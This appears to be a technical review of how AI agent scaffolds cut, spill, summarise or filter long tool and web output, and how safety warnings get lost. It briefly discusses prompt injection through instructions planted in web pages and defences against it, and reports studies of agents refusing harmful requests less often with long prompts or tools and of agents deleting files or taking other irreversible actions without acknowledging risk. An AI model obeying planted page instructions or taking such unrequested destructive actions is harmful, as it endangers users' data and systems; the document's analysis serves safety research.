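Agents used the tool far less when the context window was larger. In the 64 settings of the main comparison, they called it an average of 0.54 times per task with a window of 32,000 tokens, 0.069 times with 64,000, 0.011 times with 96,000 and 0.007 times, or about once in 140 tasks, with 128,000. Almost all the calls came from Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest of the four models.

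The scaffold also needs to remove less when the window is larger, so agents had fewer results to recall. The published rates count calls per task, not per removed result, so they don't show how often an agent failed to recall text it needed.

On average, agents solved a slightly smaller share of tasks with the tool, by 0.36 percentage points. In the setting with the heaviest use, Nemotron-3 30B averaged 4.3 recalls per task and solved seven of 89 tasks, compared with ten without the tool. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

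The scaffold's advice may also help explain the low rates. The stub suggested reading the file or running the command again, and the tool's description recommended recall mainly for output that is hard to reproduce.

More importantly, this study removed old observations that the model had already received. In the PHREEQC runs, an agent that skipped the report had never seen any of it. Fan and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about how agents treat a file they have never opened.

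### Search results delivered as files

File delivery has also been harmful outside chemistry, though less consistently. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 116 questions about long past conversations. The agents searched the conversations either for exact text or by similarity of meaning. In one condition the scaffold returned the matches inline, and in the other it wrote them to a file that the agent had to open. The team tested its own scaffold, Chronos, and three from AI companies.

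| Model and scaffold | Text search, inline | Text search, file | Meaning search, inline | Meaning search, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7% | 68.1% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 83.6% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 55.2% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% | 75.0% |
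| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 91.4% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 87.1% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 74.1% |

For text search, file delivery lowered accuracy in nine of the ten pairs and made no difference in the other. In two of those nine, the drop was a single question. For meaning search, accuracy rose in five pairs and fell in five. One possible reason is that meaning search returns more passages that are merely similar, so keeping them out of the prompt helps somewhat.

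GPT-5.4 lost 37.9 points on text search in the Codex scaffold but only 2.6 in the Chronos scaffold. Chronos puts 15 search results into the prompt before the agent begins, so an agent that ignored the file still had some evidence to work with. This may explain part of the difference, but Sen and colleagues did not analyse the agents' individual steps, so nobody knows how often an agent left the file unopened.

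The individual figures should also be read with caution. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% in the paper's first experiment and 94.0% in its second, apparently with the same inline text search. This unexplained 17.3-point gap is larger than six of the nine losses.

### A warning in an unopened report

Output is *recoverable* if the agent can still get it, and *read* once the relevant part has reached the model. A design rule such as Joshi's, which requires the full output to stay retrievable, ensures only that the output is recoverable. GPT-5.2 could have opened each PHREEQC report with one tool call, but it left most of them unopened.

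In the formula for warnings from the first section, a cut sets the chance of delivery to zero for the copy it removes. A spill file replaces that zero with

P(agent opens the file) × P(the part it reads contains the warning, if opened).

GPT-5.2 opened the report in 40% of runs, so a warning printed only there could have reached the model only in those runs.

None of these studies included a safety warning, so this example is an inference. Engineers use PHREEQC to predict corrosion and mineral deposits in geothermal wells. Suppose one of them asks an agent for the pH of a well's brine, and the simulator's report contains the invented line "Temperature outside the valid range; do not use these results for design". The agent has had the simulator write the pH to a separate file, so it opens that file, finds a plausible number and passes it on. The number may match the one in the report, but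 the file contains only what the agent requested. The agent therefore misses the warning, which it had no reason to expect or request.

Having the number also removes the usual reason to look further. An agent can tell that something is missing when its result is cut off in the middle of a list, but if it has a complete file of its own with everything the task required, nothing about the answer would prompt it to open the report.

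In every condition, the scaffold returned the last 4,000 characters that PHREEQC printed to the terminal, so the model would have seen a warning there even if it skipped the report. If the warning had its own section heading, that heading could also have appeared in the index. But for a report with more than 50 headings, the scaffold listed only the first 25 and the last 25, leaving out any in the middle.

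Opening the file may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues counted a report as opened if any part of it reached the agent. If an agent opened a report of more than 20,000 characters without specifying lines, the scaffold usually returned only the first and last 80 lines. The successful instruction told the agent to read the section containing the quantity it needed, so the agent could still miss a warning in another section. A rule requiring the agent to read something before acting would have to specify which part to read.

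Even a warning in the same prompt as the number might have no effect. In 12 runs, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 received both the report's correctly rounded value and a longer number that matched a wrong option when shortened. They answered correctly in only three of those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 32 of 33.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording which parts of a saved output the agent loaded. The spill file alone would show only that a warning had been available. The record would let a developer investigating an accident tell whether the agent had ignored the warning or never received it.

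## Web pages delivered in part

The complete PHREEQC report was on disk, even if the agent never opened it. An agent that reads a web page often has no complete copy to open. The page arrives as HTML, which mixes text with menus, styling and scripts. A fetching tool has to extract the text, convert it and fit it within a limit, and a warning can be lost at any of these steps. Some tools then pass the text to a second model and give the agent only that model's answer, which can also leave out the warning.

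### From the website to the model

Many sites load part of a page's text only after a browser runs the page's scripts. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* states that the page-fetching tool for developers who use the Claude API does not support such pages. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports an independent test in which this tool fetched a long tutorial and returned only the title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu. The instructions for Python, Java and other languages were missing, and any warning among them would have been missing too.

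The download can also be out of date. The Claude API tool returns a stored copy of a page by default, although developers using newer versions of the tool can request a fresh one. A stored copy may lack a correction or security notice that the site has just added.

Next, the tool tries to separate the article from the rest of the page. Model Context Protocol's *Fetch MCP Server* documents a small server that MCP's developers publish for reading web pages. The server uses software similar to a browser's reading mode, which keeps what looks like the main text. Such software is supposed to drop banners, but a site may use a banner for the notice "You are reading the documentation for an old version". According to newer documentation from Model Context Protocol, the server simplifies pages with one program if the computer has Node.js and another if it doesn't, so the same page could lose different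 text on two machines.

The server then converts the article to Markdown, a plain-text format with marks for headings and links. The conversion drops colour and position, so a red warning box can become an ordinary paragraph.

A length limit removes the end of the page, where writers usually put footnotes and some news sites put corrections. A table might give a safe dose with a small "3" beside it, while the footnote restricting that dose to adults falls beyond the limit.

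If a tool removes too little of the layout, the leftover menus use up the limit. Agent Ecosystem Testing measured the Claude API tool's output with a script and found that menus and similar material before the first heading made up 81% of a short documentation page and 97.5% of a long one. With a 5,000-token limit, the text of one tutorial page ended inside a menu link, before the tutorial began.

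The model is also bad at estimating how much text it has received. Claude estimated the short page at 13,700 characters in one run and 14,200 in another, but the script counted 25,925.

### Three fetching tools

| | MCP fetch server | Claude Code's WebFetch | Claude API tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default limit | 5,000 characters | 100,000 characters | No default listed |
| What the model receives | The start of the converted page | Usually a second model's answer | The page's text |
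| Notice of a cut | Yes, without the amount missing | Yes, with the amount unread, in recent versions | None documented |
| Way to continue | Request a later starting position | Fetch the next part, change the question or use `curl` | None documented |

The MCP server starts at character 0. If the page is longer than 5,000 characters, the server adds a marker with an instruction to call the tool again with a `start_index` of 5000. The model can also request a larger portion. The marker does not give the page's length.

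In an older version of Model Context Protocol's code, the server added this marker to every portion of a long page, including the last, so a model that followed the guidance would have kept requesting text that did not exist. A later version adds the marker only if text remains. The older version also downloaded the page again for each portion, so if the page changed between downloads, the agent could miss a sentence between two portions.

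According to the server's documentation, delivering a page in portions lets models read it "until they find the information they need". Stopping there is sensible when looking up a fact, but an agent looking for an installation command will stop when it finds the command, even if the next portion explains when the command is dangerous.

Claude Code's WebFetch takes a web address and a question. Anthropic states that, from version 2.1.290, if a page has more than 100,000 characters, the result includes how much went unread so that Claude can fetch the next part. Earlier documentation, quoted in Pahwa's *WebFetch is 'lossy' by design*, mentioned only that large pages "are truncated to a fixed character limit before processing". Pahwa works for Zyte, which sells a competing fetching service.

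The Claude API tool cuts a page only if the developer has set a limit. The documented result contains the page's address, content and retrieval time, but no field showing whether the page was cut. The tool also has no documented option to start partway through a page. If the limit removes the end of a page, the model's only sign of this may be a sentence that breaks off.

A newer version of this tool lets Claude write code that filters the page before any of it reaches the context window. This saves tokens on a long page, but the filter, like a `grep` search, can easily leave out a warning that Claude did not expect.

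### When a second model answers

For *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, Shilkov (2025) inspected Claude Code while it was running and recovered the prompt for the second model, which was then the small, fast Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt contained the page's text, the agent's question, and instructions to answer concisely using only that text. The instructions also limited quotations to 125 characters and required everything else to be reworded.

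Anthropic calls WebFetch "lossy by design" and notes that the tool may report that a page doesn't mention something only because the question didn't ask about it. An agent that asks "Which command installs this package?" may therefore get a correct command without the condition for using it safely.

The rewording is a smaller risk, but it matters when a warning depends on exact conditions. It could turn "Do not run this on a replica unless replication has stopped" into "be careful with replicas". Nobody has published a measurement of how often this happens in Claude Code.

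Omissions are also harder to notice in a summary than in a truncated page, because a summary ends normally whether or not it left out something important. Shilkov accepts that the answer will sometimes omit relevant details and considers the trade-off reasonable for looking up one fact on a page.

Shilkov found that Claude Code's search tool gave the model only the titles and addresses of search results, although Anthropic's search service also returned the date of each site's last update. Without the date, an agent choosing between two guides might not notice that one was years old.

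### A constructed example: the installation guide

Suppose an agent has to install a database program on a server that already runs an older version. The program's installation guide is 12,400 characters long after conversion to Markdown. The setup command is at character 3,100, and this warning is at character 7,600:

`Setup erases any existing database in the data folder. Back it up first.`

The MCP fetch server delivers characters 0 to 4,999, which include the command but not the warning. One more call would deliver the warning. The agent already has what it was looking for, but it might still make that call because the marker shows that text is missing. In the middleware logs described earlier, however, no agent asked for a second page.

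In Claude Code, the whole guide fits within the limit, so the second model reads the warning. The agent has asked, "Which commands install this program on Ubuntu?" The second model might include the warning, but the agent didn't ask for it and the model is prompted to be concise. It would be safer for the agent to also ask about anything that could affect existing data.

With no limit set, the Claude API tool delivers the whole guide, which is only about 3,100 tokens. The guide would normally also fit within a limit of 5,000 tokens. But if about 21,000 characters of menus came first, as on the short page that Agent Ecosystem Testing measured, the limit would cut off both the command and the warning.

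That last result is the least useful to the agent, but it is safer than the first because an agent without a command has to keep looking and may then find the warning. The agent that received the first 5,000 characters can erase the database without looking further.

### What tests of web agents found

In *Needle in the Web*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find a particular web page from a vague description. They took articles from seven websites, including Wikipedia, CNN and the preprint site arXiv, and had a language model extract factual claims from each. They ranked the claims by how closely each matched the article's overall subject, then used the three most central for an easy query and the three least central for a hard one. They also replaced names with vague words such as "someone". The agent had to find one page that mentioned all three claims, and a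 language model judged the answer.

| System | Easy | Hard | All 663 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 53.6% | 13.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| DeepResearcher | 57.7% | 12.7% | 32.9% |
| Search-R1 | 50.9% | 9.9% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 13.2% | 30.2% |
| CognitiveKernel-Pro | 16.7% | 7.6% | 12.4% |

Human experts could find most of the pages. They tried 84 of the queries, with a limit of 15 minutes each, and succeeded on 85.7% of the easy ones and 78.6% of the hard ones.

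The hard queries resemble searching for a warning, because a warning is often only loosely related to a page's main subject. But the low scores on these queries do not show that agents lost text from the pages, because search engines also tend to rank pages by their main subject, and an agent may never have reached the right page. The models are also old, and newer ones may do much better.

The agents' logs are more direct evidence of incomplete pages. All three open-source agents, DeepResearcher, Search-R1 and CognitiveKernel-Pro, frequently failed to get a page's full contents and received an empty response or an error instead, even on CNN and arXiv. Wang and colleagues blame simplistic methods of extracting text from HTML. That may explain the failures of the two agents that used basic Python libraries, but CognitiveKernel-Pro used an automated browser and had the same problem.

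Search-R1 also split each page into chunks and gave the model only those that overlapped with the search engine's snippet. The agent sometimes did not choose the right page even when it appeared in the search results. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the missing chunks and saw similar cases in Sonar's intermediate steps. Their explanation is plausible because a chunk might contain only one of the three claims, but they did not count these cases or run the same agent with whole pages. DeepResearcher, which did not use this method, scored only two points higher than Search-R1 overall, and the two agents differ in other ways.

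More recent tests suggest that coding assistants still receive incomplete pages. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Copilot’s Web Fetch Behavior, Copilot-interpreted* covers 55 tests of GitHub Copilot on 11 pages, with 2026 models such as GPT-5.4. It records truncation in 54 tests and an average output of 29,239 characters. The pages ranged from about 2 KB to 256 KB, so either Copilot shortened even small pages or the tests counted some complete pages as truncated. The second is possible because one of the signs of truncation was the model's own statement that the page was truncated.

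Such statements are unreliable. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Cursor’s Web Fetch Behavior, Cursor-interpreted* describes 26 tests in which the model sometimes claimed to have the "full content" when it returned only part of the page. Cursor's cuts fell between sentences or sections, which keeps the text readable but leaves no broken sentence to show that something is missing.

### Does a limit keep out hostile instructions?

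Giving the model less of each page could improve security. Attackers can plant instructions in web pages for agents to follow, but instructions beyond the limit cannot affect the model because it never receives them. For example, if strangers can write only in the comments at the bottom of a page, cutting the page off after the article would remove anything they had planted.

The same cut would also remove an honest comment such as "This command deleted my database". The cut protects the agent only until it requests the next portion, which contains both.

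Attackers who control the whole page can put their instruction at the top. Under the MCP server's default settings, an instruction in the first 5,000 characters of the 12,400-character guide would always reach the model. Attackers could also use text near the top to tell the agent that the rest of the page is irrelevant. An honest author usually puts a warning next to the step it concerns, without knowing where a tool will cut. If the warning were equally likely to be anywhere in the guide, it would be in the first portion only about 40% of the time.

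Shilkov's better argument for the second model is that an attacker has to mislead that model first and then the agent, through a reworded summary. Shilkov presents this as speculation and says it is not bulletproof. The post also says the prompt instructs the second model not to obey the page, but the prompt it reproduces contains no such instruction and only requires an answer based on the page's content.

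Adding that instruction would probably help, but a second model that discards anything resembling a command might discard genuine warnings along with attacks. Warnings are often written as commands, such as "Stop and make a backup before continuing".

Another defence is to restrict what the agent can do after reading a hostile page. The Claude API tool can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, which makes it harder for an attacker to make the agent leak private data in a new address. In *Claude API*, Willison singled out this approach as particularly interesting, although Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains. The restriction applies wherever the hostile text is on the page, and it removes no genuine warnings.

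## Giving the model the whole output

A scaffold could avoid these losses by delivering every output in full. The model would then receive every warning the tools printed, but it would have to spot them in a much longer prompt. Two studies from 2025 found that long inputs made models less accurate and changed how often they refused harmful requests. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, but 2026 tests of newer models found related problems.

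### Longer tool results

In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models JSON data from real web services, such as hotel listings and company filings, and asked questions about it. Some questions needed a single value, such as the area of a hotel room. Others required picking out several records or combining them.

To test the effect of length, the researchers merged records into tool results of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. They marked an answer correct only if it matched the expected one, apart from small differences in capitalization or rounding. A model that put the right value inside a sentence got no credit, so the scores don't separate missed values from badly formatted answers.

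Accuracy generally fell as the results grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large, which had the steepest decline. Kate and colleagues don't state whether these are relative declines or percentage points, but the figure for Mistral Large is probably relative. It could lose 91 points only if it started at 91% or higher, and in the main experiment it answered 61% of all questions correctly and 87% of those that needed a single value. A relative decline of 91% from 87% would leave about 8%. For GPT-4o, the two interpretations differ little.

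In the 80,000-token results, models also tended to do better when the record containing the answer came late. Across the eight positions the researchers tested, accuracy varied by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. If the same is true of warnings, models would be most likely to overlook those near the beginning of a long output, which a head cut would have kept.

Removing irrelevant data raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. The researchers used the known answers to reduce each result to the fields that the question required, which shortened the average result from about 61,000 characters to 5,100. Removing only irrelevant data would therefore work better than delivering the full output, but a scaffold could do this only with advance information about which data the model needed.

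### Longer prompts and refusals

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured task success and refusals on AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and both harmful requests and similar harmless ones. The study used the task versions with step-by-step instructions to limit the effect of task difficulty.

They then lengthened the prompt with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, placed before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

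| Model | Context window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points | Fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Not tested beyond 10,000 tokens | Stayed very high |

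The paper's two figures for Grok 4 Fast are inconsistent. The abstract gives about 10%, but the results section reports that the rate halved. Most of the drop in the model's task performance came between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, when the padding filled at most 5% of the model's advertised context window.

Padding with fiction reduced GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmful tasks the least, followed by the Wikipedia articles, random tokens and other task descriptions. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated faster when the padding came after the task. An agent's prompt has a similar order, with the user's request first and tool results accumulating after it. But this padding was part of the initial prompt, and random tokens don't resemble tool output such as a build log.

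The refusal rates are hard to interpret. Grok 4 Fast refused less often with 200,000 tokens of padding, but at that length it could not complete even harmless tasks, so it was not necessarily more dangerous. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals in other models. They also found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had used at least one tool. A late refusal may not prevent harm if the agent has already done something irreversible.

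### What newer models still get wrong

Long inputs also reduced accuracy in tests of newer models. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 kinds of office task that involved simulated email, calendars and online shops. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of data increased, measured by how many tokens of tool output an agent would need to read. Each model attempted 75 tasks at each length.

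| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Part of Claude Opus 4.5's decline came from truncation. Its window held 200,000 tokens, and the scaffold dropped the oldest text when a run exceeded that. With 128,000 tokens of data, its runs averaged 433,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens with the same amount of data, within its 400,000-token window, so most of them probably lost no text. It still solved only about half as many tasks as it had with 8,000 tokens of data. Longer prompts may not explain the whole drop in performance, because more data can also mean more work, such as more exams to enter in a schedule.

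In one run, an agent had to list every product in a shop's catalogue that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and stopped. Zeng and colleagues think the long result made the agent assume it had seen the whole catalogue. In another run, an agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

Newer models can often find one item in a long text, but they have more trouble when other items closely resemble it. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models lists of words totalling about 128,000 tokens. The models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had to find a run of five words in alphabetical order. Accuracy fell when the list also contained eight near misses, each with one pair of words out of order.

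The Terraform plan from the constructed example poses a similar problem. Its 150 resource headings look alike, and most would end in "will be created" or "will be updated in-place". A model that reads the whole plan has to notice the one that ends in "must be replaced". This comparison is an inference, since Jain and Velingker didn't test warnings.

Agents can do better when they read a long input selectively than when they receive all of it. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 long inputs either in the prompt or as files that the agent could read in parts. Across seven benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 points higher with the files. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40.0 points higher with them, although some inputs were too long for its context window.

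In the PHREEQC experiment, by contrast, delivering the output as a file made GPT-5.2 less accurate, and the agent often answered from a file of its own instead of the report. Belcak and colleagues' agents had no such file to use instead, and their instructions included examples of how to read a file selectively.

Their agents also had a question to answer, which guided their search. On two of the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5's conversations stayed roughly the same length however long the documents were, so it read a smaller share of the longer ones. This is efficient for answering a question, but it would make the agent less likely to come across an unexpected warning.

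### Text that agents receive and ignore

Agents can also ignore useful information that is stated plainly. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three agent benchmarks. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they added a command to the help text with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b received this note in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in 0.5%.

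The gap was smaller in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where the solution was in a file called `solution.sh`. Three models came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. After coming across the file, gpt-oss-120b used it 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 46% at the highest. In AppWorld, more reasoning made almost no difference.

An agent might have noticed the solution and avoided it because using it looked like cheating. Engländer and colleagues counted only whether the agent's commands referred to the solution, so their results can't show whether an agent avoided it or missed it. Agents may also pay more attention to warnings than to shortcuts. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that an agent will act on an unexpected line just because the scaffold delivered it.

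Recent models also refuse harmful requests less often when they use tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that included an image. The models could use tools to zoom in, label objects, read text or run code. For all 11, the average rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

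One possible reason is that tool results push the original request further back in the prompt. Repeating the request and image just before the answer reduced failures by an average of 7.6%. The content of the results seems to matter little, because a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to about as many failures as a real one. The fake tool still added an image to the prompt, so the longer prompt could have contributed. The researchers did not vary the length of each result, so we can't tell from their data whether long outputs in particular weaken refusals.

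### Removed warnings and overlooked warnings

In the earlier formula for warnings, giving the model the whole output raises the chance of delivery to one, but it may lower the chance that the model notices the warning. None of these studies measured by how much.

For a single output, full delivery does not have to work very well to be the safer choice. The three simple cuts in the Terraform example each kept 256 of 1,400 lines, or 18%. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be on any line, and the agent always notices it if it survives the cut. The agent would then catch 18% of warnings, so full delivery would be better if it noticed more than 18% of them in the complete plan. If the agent also recovered 30% of the warnings that the cut removed, the threshold would be higher:

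18% + 82% × 30% ≈ 43%

At 50 characters a line, the whole plan is about 17,500 tokens. That is near the short end of the range Kate and colleagues tested, so a capable model would probably do better than either threshold.

Over a long run, however, each output stays in the prompt and can affect how well the model reads everything else. Ten plans of this length would total 175,000 tokens. In *LOCA-bench*, the number of tasks GPT-5.2 solved had already fallen by about half with less data than that. Giving an agent every routine log in full could cause it to overlook a later warning or a restriction in the user's request.

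Neither design is safe by default, because cutting the output can remove a warning and delivering all of it relies on the model to notice one line among thousands. Better models, more reasoning and clearer instructions can help only if the warning was delivered but overlooked. An overlooked warning also stays in the conversation, where the model may notice it later or another program can search for it.

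### Why a larger window does not end truncation

A larger context window leaves room for longer outputs, but a scaffold with a fixed limit on each result will still cut any output that exceeds it. The kernel-trace agent lost records this way when its window was nearly empty. GPT-5.6 Sol's window of 1.05 million tokens could hold the Terraform plan 60 times over, but a scaffold that limited each result to 10,000 tokens, the default in Codex's code mode, would still cut the plan.

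A developer could instead make the limit depend on the space left in the context window. The scaffold would then deliver more output when the window was nearly empty, but it could include a command's warning early in a run and cut it when the same command ran again later.

Some outputs are also too long for many models' windows. About 20% of the responses that Kate and colleagues collected would not fit in a window of 65,000 tokens, and about 5% would not fit in one of 128,000. The longest response about company filings had almost 5 million characters, roughly 1.25 million tokens. The researchers left these very long responses out of their tests, so their results cover only outputs that a scaffold could have delivered whole.

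Agents may also behave less safely as the context window fills up. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in an audit of long agent runs. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acted without acknowledging any risk. Many happened late in a run, when the context was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed other resources so that it could continue. Late steps differ from early ones in other ways, so the fuller context may not have caused these actions.

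## What the alternative designs keep, cost and miss

A scaffold has alternatives to cutting output by position or delivering it in full. The table applies several of them to the 1,400-line Terraform plan, assuming 15 tokens per line.

| Design | What reaches the model | Line 620, naming the database | Cost | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-and-tail cut with recovery guidance | 128 lines from each end and advice on getting the rest | Only if the agent looks further | One or more extra calls | A warning that the agent's search term doesn't match |
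| Structure-aware cut, whole records | About 27 of the 150 changed resources | Missing | About 3,800 tokens | Any record after the limit |
| Structure-aware cut, headings only | All 150 headings | Present | About 2,250 tokens | A harmful setting inside a record |
| Filter for "error", "fail" and "warning" | 128 lines from each end and any matching lines between them | Missing | A few extra tokens | Harm that the tool reports as a normal step |
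| Summary by a second model | A few paragraphs | Depends on the summary | A second model reads 21,000 tokens | A side effect that the question didn't mention |
| Query for "delete" actions | The database's name | Same fact delivered | One call, and a query written for Terraform | A harmful change that deletes nothing |
| Block on `terraform apply` until the agent has read the rest | All 1,400 lines | Present | 17,160 tokens for the omitted lines | A destructive command that the scaffold doesn't recognise |

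### Guidance and structure

Recovery guidance takes only a sentence, and agents in *TurnCost* narrowed their query about three-quarters of the time after receiving it. The usual advice is to search, but searching can also miss evidence. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the chemistry task in which agents had to navigate the simulator's report by keyword search. Compared with having the report inline, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 48.1% and GPT-5.2's from 67.7% to 57.6%. These figures come from one run per condition.

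A structure-aware cut keeps the text readable but can still drop important records. If it filled 256 lines with whole records, it would deliver about 27 resources and leave out the production database, which is roughly 66th in the output.

Shortening every record to its heading works much better here, because Terraform puts the planned action in the heading. The model would receive the name and planned action of all 150 resources in about a ninth of the tokens of the full plan. It would still miss harmful changes shown only inside a record. If the plan made a database reachable from the internet, for example, the heading would read only "will be updated in-place", and the scaffold would have dropped the line showing the changed setting.

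### Filters for alarm words

Developers of coding agents often want to keep error messages and drop the rest. One team tried this and gave it up, according to the source code of *atomcode-core*, part of an open-source coding agent. Until 22 April 2026, the scaffold kept lines of shell output that contained words such as "error", "FAILED" or "panic", and had special rules for a few build tools. When a compiler printed a 50-line error trace in Chinese, no line matched, and the scaffold replaced the diagnostic content with a note that it had skipped some lines. The developers deleted about 250 lines of filtering code and added a test with a Chinese error message.

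Fixed limits replaced the filter. They work in any language but again cut output by position. If shell output exceeds 300 lines, the model receives only the first 50 and the last 50. With a large context window, a 300-line output can arrive whole, but a 301-line output loses 201 lines. The model would see the Terraform plan's final count of "1 to destroy" but not the name of the database.

The scaffold also limits the combined size of all the results from one step. If the results exceed that limit, the scaffold shrinks them in proportion, so whether a warning survives can depend on which other commands the agent ran at the same time. According to a comment in the code, under an earlier, tighter limit the model saw different fragments of a file on each read and could not fit them together.

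Another agent, *zagens-cli*, still has a working filter. It keeps the first 30,000 bytes of shell output, then searches the rest for lines that look important. Its developers added the search because the agent kept rerunning a test command to find out whether the tests had passed, and it is a sensible fix for that problem.

This design does poorly on the Terraform plan. At 50 characters a line, the first 30,000 bytes end at line 600, 20 lines before the warning. The heading for the production database and the final count match none of the filter's patterns, so the model would receive neither. Yet the filter would keep a line that mentions a variable called `DB_PASSWORD`, because it matches "PASS" anywhere in a line.

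The filter would also miss some explicit warnings. It matches "warning:" at the start of a line but not "Warning:". It also stops after 80 matches, counting from the start of the omitted text, so a long series of compiler warnings could reach the limit before the line reporting a failed test. According to a comment in the code, unnecessary matches matter little because each adds only a few bytes, but they can also keep later, more important lines from being included.

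Developers could add "destroy", "delete" and "must be replaced" to such a list, and this would work for Terraform. But someone would have to anticipate the wording for each tool the agent might run, because a program that deletes what its configuration tells it to delete has no reason to report an error or print a warning. This is the kind of dependence on tools' wording that atomcode's developers decided to remove.

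### A summary or a query

A second model can recognise a planned deletion without a list of words to search for. It could read the whole plan and report that one of the 150 changes replaces the production database. Whether it does so depends on the question it is given, as with Claude Code's answers about web pages.

A model writing a summary can also drop a fact because nothing marks it as important. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested agents that needed a fact from early in a conversation after the scaffold had summarised the older part. The fact survived in the summary or the agent's notes in 38.5% of episodes when the agent had simply been shown it, and in 92% when the agent had worked it out from clues. The paper labels this comparison exploratory. Derived facts may have survived more often because the agent had already treated them as results worth stating.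 A warning that appears once in tool output is more like a fact the agent was shown, although the scaffold in this test summarised a conversation and not a single tool result.

Structured output can be filtered more exactly. Terraform can write a saved plan as JSON that lists the planned actions for each resource. A replacement appears as both a "delete" and a "create". A short program can print the name of every resource whose list contains "delete", however long the plan is. In the example, it would print only `aws_db_instance.production`.

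Querying the plan for deletions delivers the decisive fact in the fewest tokens, and it doesn't depend on the model noticing one heading among 150. The scaffold could run the query after every plan, so the agent wouldn't have to think of it. But an empty result means only that the plan deletes nothing. The plan could still open a firewall, switch off backups or give a stranger administrator rights, all of which would count as updates or creations. A good query needs a list of dangerous changes, and that list is never quite complete. Many tools also print their warnings only as ordinary text, which a query over structured data would miss.

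### Blocking a command until the agent has read the rest

A scaffold can track which parts of a result it has cut, so it could refuse an irreversible command until the agent has received them. Suppose it saves the full Terraform plan and records that the model received lines 1 to 128 and 1,273 to 1,400. If the agent then requests `terraform apply`, the scaffold rejects it and returns an instruction to read lines 129 to 1,272 first, so line 620 reaches the model before Terraform changes anything.

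There is some evidence that agents act too soon. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two scaffolds, on simulated jobs such as refunding a duplicate charge. In tasks that called for one action, 37% to 67% of the agents' actions came before they had gathered the required evidence, counting only runs in which they acted. When agents gathered the evidence first, nine of the ten model-scaffold combinations completed the task correctly at least 93% of the time. Some of that success may reflect easier tasks, since nobody required the agents to finish investigating before they acted.

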